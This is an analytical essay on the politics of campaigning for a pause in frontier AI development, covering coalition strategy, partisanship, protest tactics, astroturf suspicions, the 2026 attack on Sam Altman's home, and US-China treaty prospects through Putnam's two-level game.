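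A broad coalition may include people whose concerns can be met without a pause. Higher payments from data centres might satisfy people worried about their electricity bills, and a copyright law might satisfy illustrators. If those people made up most of the movement, a legislator could offer both measures and ignore the demand for a pause. Members who joined to prevent extinction are the hardest to satisfy with other measures, but there are fewer of them.

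Some groups unite people with different motives behind a single demand. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group accepts people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October 2026, had 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. All of them endorsed the slogan "Freeze AI Now", which does not specify which AI to freeze or for how long.

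This looks like the most promising arrangement for a pause. The partners can have different reasons as long as they ask for the same thing, because a legislator adding up her mail counts a nurse who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction equally. It would work best if the partners agreed in writing, before any negotiation, which models the freeze covers and what would end it, and if each promised not to accept a separate deal. Nurses' unions and climate groups might refuse to make that promise because they answer to their own members. A pause campaign would then do better to treat them as allies in particular fights, as Leicht suggests, and to count only its own members as the constituency for a pause.

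## Partisanship, violence and doubts about authenticity

Even a campaign that never drops its demand for a pause could make one harder to win. It might tie the idea so closely to one party that the other rejects it. One of its followers might turn to violence. Politicians who suspect that rich donors are paying for the public pressure may ignore even the genuine part.

### How an issue becomes a party marker

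Most voters have no time to study AI policy, so they take cues from politicians they already trust. If, for example, Democratic leaders call for a pause and Republican leaders ridicule it, supporters of each party learn which opinion goes with their side. A Republican who favours a pause then looks disloyal, and a Republican senator who votes for one may lose a primary.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 how powerful these cues can be. He asked American students about generous and harsh welfare policies. Liberals preferred the generous ones and conservatives the harsh ones. But when he told students which party's legislators supported each policy, they mostly followed their own party, whether the policy was generous or harsh.

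Opinion on climate change also split along party lines over about a decade. In 1997, 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 per cent. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, had become the best-known campaigner on the subject, though industry and conservative groups had also worked hard to make Republicans doubt global warming.

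In 2025 AI still looked like an exception to partisan division. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found almost no difference between the parties that June. Democrats had been less worried than Republicans in earlier Pew surveys, according to Tech Brew (2025). A gap between the parties then appeared in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

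| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2025 | 36% | 54% | Tech Brew |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The questions differ, so some of the new gap may come from the wording. But a poll that repeats its questions each year also shows a gap opening between the parties. In 2024 they had similar opinions of AI companies, but by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them while Republicans' opinions had improved, according to The Washington Times (2026).

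Party leaders have been sending clear cues. In September 2026 President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the safety warnings, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats are making anxiety about AI a theme of their 2028 campaign. Both sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are well-known progressives, which also gives Republican voters a cue, since they can guess what their side thinks of the bill without reading it.

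The parties have not yet fully divided over AI, though. In the September poll, which began less than two weeks after Trump's remarks, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Among all adults, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously even though Trump had called them a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development".

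In 2023 Elmore worried that Trump might announce that he wanted to "Pause AI", which would make the phrase useless overnight because his opponents would start to favour fast development. She accepted that any campaign for public attention runs this risk, but thought AI would become political whether or not safety campaigners took part. She proposed a coalition broad enough that nobody could assign it to one political side.

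She was right that politics would reach AI anyway. Trump, electricity bills and the super PACs have done far more to divide the parties over AI than a few thousand PauseAI supporters could. But campaigners still affect how partisan a pause becomes, because they help decide who announces it. The same bill introduced by one senator from each party would have given Republican voters a different cue, though finding a Republican sponsor might have taken another year.

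### An alliance of the populist left and right

Some campaigners hope they already have a bipartisan cause. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) reports that both men called for more AI oversight in September 2026. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator from Missouri, is investigating AI's "existential risk", and *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (Raw Story, 2026) describes his campaign as exposing a split in the party.

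Leicht thinks this is the wrong kind of bipartisanship. In *Seductive Salience*, he had already questioned whether more public attention produces better AI policy, as people assume when they count getting Sanders to talk about safety as a win. He went further in *Press Play To Continue*, written in 2026 after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Hawley expressed sympathy with their concerns. Mark Warner and John Fetterman, two moderate Democratic senators, rejected the moratorium within hours, and insults from their side included "idiocy" and "China First".

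Leicht calls the alliance a horseshoe because it joins the two ends of the political spectrum and leaves out the middle. Moderates hold most of the votes that can block a federal law, and he gives two reasons why they would stay away. Supporting an idea that both Sanders and Bannon like could get a moderate called a radical. Attacking it is an easy way for her to show that her own AI bill is not against growth or technology. A prominent pause campaign could therefore push moderates to oppose a pause publicly when they would otherwise have said nothing.

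Partisanship would make a pause harder to pass because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. If Democrats hold 56 seats, as estimated, and all of them vote to end debate, they would still need four Republicans. If Hawley joined but Warner and Fetterman refused, the pause's supporters would have 55 votes and need five more.

Leicht adds that even a victory might disappoint safety campaigners. They would be the weakest partner in the coalition, and the politicians would want something to celebrate before the presidential primaries, so limits on what companies develop internally might be dropped to get a quick deal.

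He is mostly right that such alliances rarely pass anything, but one succeeded in 2025. Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a maverick Republican, wanted the government to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump opposed them for months, and only four Republicans signed the petition that forced a vote. Yet the House then passed the bill by 427 to 1, and the Senate passed it without objection. Once a vote was certain, hardly anyone wanted to oppose the bill. An AI pause would be much easier to vote against, because a moderate could cite medicine, pensions or China.

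The middle ground has also shifted since Leicht wrote. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for slower development, which makes the idea harder to dismiss as a populist fantasy. Trump's allies still dismissed it as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

### Asking for proof instead of a pause

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, recommended a different demand, modelled on those of people in England who oppose new housing. They ask for affordable homes, protected countryside and a say for local residents, and rarely say they are against houses. They leave it to builders to find a way to build on those terms. In the 1940s the Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system that requires builders to get permission, and that system has prevented a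 great deal of building without a ban.

Clare suggested that AI campaigners should likewise ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risk and compensation for people who lose their jobs. Companies would have to prove a system safe before releasing it, or perhaps even before training it. He thought this would win support more easily than a halt, and was closer to what most people in AI safety want, which is for AI to advance safely.

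Rethink Priorities also asked about regulation in the 2023 survey that found 51 per cent support for a pause. Seventy per cent thought the government should regulate AI much as it regulates medicines, and 21 per cent did not. Support for a pause was lower partly because one in five people gave a neutral answer to that question. Among those who took a side, 67 per cent favoured a pause and 77 per cent favoured regulation. Regulation, which is Clare's demand, was therefore still more popular, but by 10 percentage points rather than 19.

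It has a clearer advantage in Congress. The FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party, although Trahan now presents AI rules as a Democratic cause.

But housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies, and no government believes it is in a housing race with China. Audits can also become a formality. Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, and a movement that asked only for audits would have found that harder to reject than one that asked for a halt. Opponents of GM crops and nuclear power said openly that they were against the technology, and some of them won.

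Clare and Elmore disagree less than their slogans suggest, because both wanted to make companies prove that their systems are safe. Campaigners who would accept safe progress can honestly demand that proof, but those who want a halt whatever the auditors find should probably say so, because opponents will eventually quote what they say in private.

### When radicals help moderates

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It can be positive, if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do. Radicals can also damage their own group, even if they help the moderates.

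Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff measured that damage in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, Americans read about or watched protests by movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Some of the protests used more extreme tactics, meaning tactics that were more harmful to others or more disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. This was largely true whatever their own politics. They saw the extreme actions as immoral and found it harder to identify with the people who took them.

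In a 2022 study, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They rated the moderate group more favourably when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, which made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison. A radical *agenda* did not have this effect if the group pursued it through ordinary tactics.

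A study of real protests found something similar. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The overall rise was small, and because the study had no comparison group, it could have had other causes.

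The finding about agendas matters for PauseAI, which makes a radical demand by legal and mostly polite means. These experiments give no reason to expect that calling for a pause makes audits look moderate, though campaigners often say it does and may be right. The effect might instead come from groups like Stop AI, a separate American group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

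Leicht argues that AI safety would not benefit in any case. The effect needs moderates who share the radicals' goal but want gentler means, and in *Press Play To Continue* he says there are none. Warner and Fetterman reject the premise of a pause, and other moderates take up AI without addressing the danger that worries Sanders. If they did adopt any of the radicals' concerns, they would choose the popular one, jobs, and leave out extinction. A moderate climate law still cuts some emissions, but a weakened AI law might do nothing about the most capable systems.

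He had also argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that radicals help moderates only if the public can tell them apart, and that AI safety groups often have the same donors and origins. Few people outside the field know the difference between a protest group and a research institute, so one group's mistakes could harm both.

The claim that there are no moderates was fairer in early 2026 than it is now. The bill that Thune and Klobuchar are working on would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, which is a milder response to the same danger. But warnings from inside the companies seem to have done more than protest to make the bill possible. Leicht's point about shared donors still holds.

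For a pause movement, the case against disruption is weaker than Feinberg's results suggest, because they measured support and the movement mainly lacks people who care enough to act. The member of Congress in the earlier example risked losing 936 votes over a pause. Suppose a series of blockades cut support among her 156,000 voters from 60 to 50 per cent but raised the share of supporters who would switch from 1 to 3 per cent. She would then risk losing 2,340 votes. But the blockades would also make some voters willing to abandon her for *supporting* a pause, and nobody has measured how many. A hunger strike, like the one an activist held outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, shows commitment without harming or delaying anyone else, so it probably avoids most of this backlash.

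Wasow's study of the 1960s suggests that violent protest moved white voters towards the protesters' opponents. If a pause movement turned violent, moderate politicians would have to spend their time condemning the violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He had written online about the danger of human extinction from AI. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

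The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, which anyone can join. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that the group encouraged him, but opponents can still bring up the messages when PauseAI asks for a meeting.

Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack, while people who work on AI safety quickly condemned it. Online comments are a poor sample of the public, but they suggest that some of the anger at AI executives has little to do with the safety movement. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. It cites the climate movement, which told the public for decades that the stakes were existential without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

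That is encouraging, but it is only one movement, and its message was less immediate. Telling tens of millions of people that a few companies may soon kill them will reach more unstable people than telling a few thousand. If one convinced person in ten million turned violent, convincing 50 million Americans would produce about five attackers. No code of conduct can eliminate that risk, but organisers can ban talk of violence, report threats to the police and keep executives' home addresses out of their materials.

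Organisations can also act quickly when one of their own goes too far. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. The centre lost a skilled communicator but gave legislators a clear reason to distinguish it from people who talk like that.

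The attack does not seem to have discredited public concern about AI. Five months later, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though the poll cannot show how many would have said so without the attack.

### Support that looks paid for

"Astroturf" is support that appears to come from ordinary people but that a company or donor has arranged. Politicians look out for it because they use letters and protests to estimate what many other voters think. According to *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, a legislator cares mainly about whether the 5,000 voters in an anti-AI movement reflect a much larger public mood, and not much about winning their votes. If someone recruited and placed those voters strategically, they are weaker evidence of that mood.

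A hypothetical example shows how much less a legislator can learn from calls when a campaign can generate them. Suppose voters in one district in five care strongly about AI. In a given week, 80 per cent of those districts would each produce 500 calls, but only 10 per cent of the others would. A legislator who gets 500 calls should then raise her estimate of the probability that her district cares from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. Now suppose a well-funded campaign can raise the share of indifferent districts that produce 500 calls from 10 per cent to 70 per cent. The same calls should then raise her estimate only to 22 per cent, even if every caller is sincere.

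Leicht therefore fears that building a movement could devalue existing support. He wrote in 2025 that senior officials in the Trump administration were watching where AI safety money went, and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's main funders. Once they learned that those funders were also paying for a mass movement, they might dismiss ordinary voters as well.

Others have made the charge in public. Marc Andreessen, whose money helped start the largest pro-industry super PAC, has called efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" backed by "unaccountable dark money". When protesters marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks. Some of Trump's allies make a related accusation, that the leading AI companies are raising safety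 alarms to win rules that suit them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried.

Industry groups face the same suspicion, often with good reason. In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A college student on the other side had used software to submit 7.7 million. After episodes like this, a sensible official will discount any flood of identical messages, whichever side it appears to support.

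Outside money does not make supporters fake, however, and politicians who assume it does may underestimate real opposition. Most of the citizen groups in Walker's survey needed a patron to get started. In April 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, dismissed the Tea Party as astroturf from some of the richest people in America. It had rich backers, but its crowds were real. The following year her party lost 63 House seats and she lost the speakership.

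Doing without a movement also has drawbacks. A British PauseAI activist says that politicians often ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. An expert who cannot point to public support looks like someone with a private cause.

Publishing every large donation would stop opponents from presenting one as a secret. It would also show how much a group depends on a few people, so it works best for groups with many small donors. Independent local groups also help, because a legislator can check them herself. If 20 people from her district ask for a meeting, run their own chapter and come back six months later, she does not need to know who paid for the website, because they can tell her who they are and how they became involved.

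PauseAI could become much harder to dismiss while still fairly small. Five thousand members paying $5 a month would cover the $300,000 a year its executive team needs. Several times that many people joined its British branch in the surge of September 2026, and most of them have probably never been asked for $5.

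## From national pressure to an international agreement

Even a movement strong enough to win a pause in the United States would have no electoral influence over China's government. If the United States stopped frontier training alone, companies elsewhere could continue, and some of the American industry's money and engineers would probably move to them. Leicht expects development to move abroad after a national pause, perhaps to countries where voters have no say over it.

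### What a halt in one country would do

Suppose American companies are 12 months from building a system that nobody can control, and Chinese companies are 18 months away. A permanent American halt would postpone the danger by six months. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers had been learning from American models, and shorter if American engineers moved abroad to continue their work.

A shortage of chips would slow the move. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, though he had an obvious reason to say the policy was working. Leicht replies that export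 controls do not stop supply chains from moving over time, or other countries from pooling the chips they already have. A national pause might therefore gain months or a few years, but it would be a poor way to get a lasting halt.

PauseAI agrees that a unilateral pause is "no long-term answer", as Da Rui and Fournes put it, and asks for a treaty for that reason. This makes the argument for a mass constituency harder to defend, because pressure on one government has to produce an agreement among several.

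### Putnam's two-level game

A leader who negotiates a treaty has to satisfy both foreign governments and people at home. Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each has to get it ratified at home. Putnam used "ratification" to mean any approval that a deal needs in practice, whether from a legislature, a ministry, the army or the public. Every side must approve the same text, so if one side changes it, the talks reopen.

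Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a country would ratify. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it weakens the negotiator, because the other side can push her further. A negotiator who can truthfully say that her legislature would reject a concession may get better terms.

The size of the win-set depends partly on what people expect if the talks fail. Those who think they would lose little can hold out for better terms. A movement that convinces voters the AI race is dangerous could make a treaty easier to ratify, because senators would compare its flaws with the danger of having no treaty.

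Suppose the United States and China have agreed on everything except how many surprise inspections each may make of the other's data centres every year, and that China's leaders would accept at most 20.

| Mood of American voters | Fewest inspections that 67 senators would accept | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest in AI | 30 | None |
| Afraid of AI | 12 | 12 to 20 inspections |
| Afraid of AI and of Chinese cheating | 25 | None |

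Public fear of AI makes a deal possible because it leads the senators who decide the vote to accept weaker inspections. If voters also believe that China will cheat, those senators will demand stricter inspections than China will allow, and the deal will fail even though the public is as worried about AI as before. Campaigners could accidentally cause this by using stories about reckless Chinese laboratories to get attention.

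Putnam thought publicity often made agreement harder, because it drew in people who were less worried about the talks failing. Publicity seems to have made both sides less flexible in the Panama Canal talks, and he gave this as one reason diplomats like secrecy. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson instead toured the country to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

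Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit, is more encouraging. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to lift its controls on oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped that minority win. American officials occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder. Safety-minded officials in Washington and Beijing could use each other's demands in the same way, without first winning over their whole governments.

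An AI treaty would still need 67 votes in the Senate. If Democrats hold 56 seats and all vote for it, 11 Republicans would have to join them. Broad but quiet public support may not be enough. In 1999 about four in five Americans favoured the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. A president could instead ask Congress to approve an agreement as an ordinary law, as Nixon did with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972. That would now take, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House.

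Foreign governments also have to believe that the United States will keep its word. Putnam distinguished a government that chooses to cheat from one that makes a promise sincerely but cannot get it approved at home. A later president may also abandon a deal, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. An organised constituency in both parties would make an American promise more credible, because politicians who broke it would lose votes. Expert briefings cannot easily provide that assurance, so credibility may be the best international argument for a mass movement.

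Public pressure could also weaken the American bargaining position. If Chinese leaders expected voters to force a halt in the United States, they could wait and offer nothing in return. Campaigners therefore have a tactical reason to demand a treaty, besides their worry that development would move abroad.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Campaigners have twice helped win a treaty banning a weapon over the objections of major powers. Six aid and human rights organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then moved the talks out of a UN forum where any government could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries eventually joined.

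The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but it still had a large effect. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Even the United States hardly used such mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The restraint weakened when governments felt threatened. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave the treaty.

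The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons copied much of this approach. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so the treaty has not bound any country that has nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will slowly make the weapons less acceptable, and some investors now avoid the companies that make them.

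Each country that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whatever other countries do. Frontier AI is much more like nuclear weapons, because a few countries hold nearly all the capability. A hundred governments could sign a pause without stopping a single training run at OpenAI or DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. One uncontrolled system could also harm people in every country that signed.

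However, countries without frontier AI companies have some power that the supporters of the nuclear ban lacked. The nuclear powers needed nothing from Austria or Mexico as important as the chip supplies from the Netherlands and Taiwan. But those two countries would find it very hard to cut off supplies against American wishes, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Netherlands has restricted its exports to China largely under pressure from Washington.

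Both campaigns were networks of organisations with small central staffs, rather than mass movements like the nuclear freeze, and they worked closely with friendly governments. Their record is stronger evidence for the value of skilled outside pressure than for the value of a large membership.

### Public pressure in China

China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so a constituency cannot threaten to vote them out as it could a senator. Citizens can still petition officials, complain on government websites and sometimes protest. In one experiment, the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. Officials were about a third more likely to reply if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to their superiors.

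Protest can change larger decisions too. In 2007 thousands of people marched against a planned chemical plant in Xiamen, China, and the authorities moved it to another part of the province, where it later exploded twice. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within about two weeks. The virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protests were probably only one cause.

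A national campaign against frontier AI in China would be far more difficult. People would be opposing a government priority because of a danger they could not yet see, and Chinese censors are especially quick to remove posts that might lead to collective action. Foreign groups must also register with the police and find an official sponsor. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote their appeal. It might build chapters in Japan or South Korea, but it should not expect to build an independent one in Shanghai.

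Chinese people are also unusually positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the general population, and some people may not want to criticise a national project to a pollster. Da Rui and Fournes argue that this optimism coexists with sharp concern about particular catastrophic risks. That is plausible, but there is still no sign of large numbers of Chinese people demanding a halt.

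### What Chinese leaders might accept

When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this response reflected the rivalry with Washington and may not last. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he suggests that China's position could change as its companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

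Other official statements are more cautious about AI. Thorbecke (2026) reports in a newspaper column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China has announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, and that an official of its economic planning agency said no company, industry or country could handle safety alone. Thorbecke also reports that the third version of China's AI safety framework, released in September, covers the loss of human control. Da Rui and Fournes say the 2025 version already did, so the concern is probably older than the latest American warnings.

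Chinese companies have started to publish more about safety, from a very low base. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Zhipu, said that AI able to improve itself would require international cooperation, but none of these companies has proposed to stop development.

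Thorbecke's best argument is that the Communist Party, which works so hard to control society, has little reason to tolerate machines it cannot control. It could restrict them even if nobody protested, much as a democratic government might on national security grounds.

Putnam's theory also suggests that Chinese leaders could agree to a pause without a mass movement. Leaders who face less domestic pressure can get a wider range of agreements ratified, and China's legislature does not normally reject what the country's leaders sign. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and stopped its own tests that year, with no mass campaign behind the decision. The leadership would still need cooperation from the army, the ministries and the provinces that have invested in AI. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

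A mass constituency would therefore probably affect China only indirectly, by persuading its leaders that Americans wanted a lasting agreement and would keep their side of it.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Elite diplomacy put AI risk before Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026, although few people were marching for a pause. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September summit. The company leaders' warnings came less than two weeks before the summit.

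At that summit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not show that he shares campaigners' fears. According to China's account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, President Xi Jinping offered to work with the United States to prevent the misuse of AI.

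The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions without a human. Thorbecke called this commitment "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". It goes only a little beyond what Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons in 2024.

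Before the first of these meetings, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. That still seems right. The new American chip limits came in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Two wider initiatives followed a similar pattern. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks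 later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he cannot oblige them to negotiate one.

Officials did all this in about two months, much faster than any mass movement could have grown, partly because nobody had to give up anything valuable. A pause would need an agreed definition of the systems it covers and a way to check that each side had stopped. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have called for tools to make deliberate pacing possible, and Singer warns that the science of checking compliance is still young. Mass protests could give governments a reason to fund that research, but the protesters could not do it themselves.

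### The dispute over a national pause

Leicht thinks electoral pressure would produce the wrong kind of pause. Congress could halt American development in months, while a treaty might take years. Politicians in a hurry would pass the national law and promise to deal with the rest of the world later. He expects export controls to be among the details that safety campaigners lose in the bargaining.

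He thinks that outcome would be worse than no pause. Several private companies now lead the field, so they can check one another, and democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their voters and legislators some power over AI. If the industry restarted elsewhere, it might choose places where nobody could stop it again. In his view, a treaty would not easily solve this, because one country that refused to sign could become a haven for developers, and the United States no longer has enough influence to persuade every government to join.

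The point about havens is too strong for the first few years. A small country that wanted frontier AI would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and experienced engineers, and the treaty's members could refuse to supply the chips. Leicht's argument also depends on his belief that AI development is going fairly well. Someone who expects the current course to end in disaster has much less to lose by disrupting it, and might accept even a six-month delay.

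Leicht's political prediction looks better. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause American development without waiting for China. Its sponsors have good reasons to begin with the companies they can regulate, but Leicht feared that the United States would pause first.

Da Rui and Fournes reply that they ask for a treaty, "never a unilateral pause", and plan to press several governments at once. They list the slogan "West pauses, China wins" among the ways their movement could fail, and consider that failure reversible. This answers only part of the objection. They mostly describe a movement that people *see* as one-sided, which better messages might correct. Leicht is worried that an actual law could drive companies away, and better messages would not bring them back.

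Congress could reduce the risk by making a national pause conditional. The law might take effect only when China adopted comparable limits, or it might start with a halt of a few months that would end unless other countries joined. In the earlier example, if nobody moved abroad, American companies could stop for up to six months before Chinese ones caught up. But conditions can be too strict. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it had still not taken effect almost three decades after it opened for signature.

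A movement can ask for such a clause, but it does not write the final text. Its best chance of influence is to publish its minimum terms early and promise to oppose any bill that lacks them. For the threat to work, supporters would have to campaign against a law that its sponsors called a pause, perhaps after years of asking for one. PauseAI's simple demand protects it from capture but leaves its members poorly prepared to argue against such a law. Legislative staff and treaty negotiators will have more control over the conditions, so the movement would need insiders it trusted to explain which version was worth supporting.
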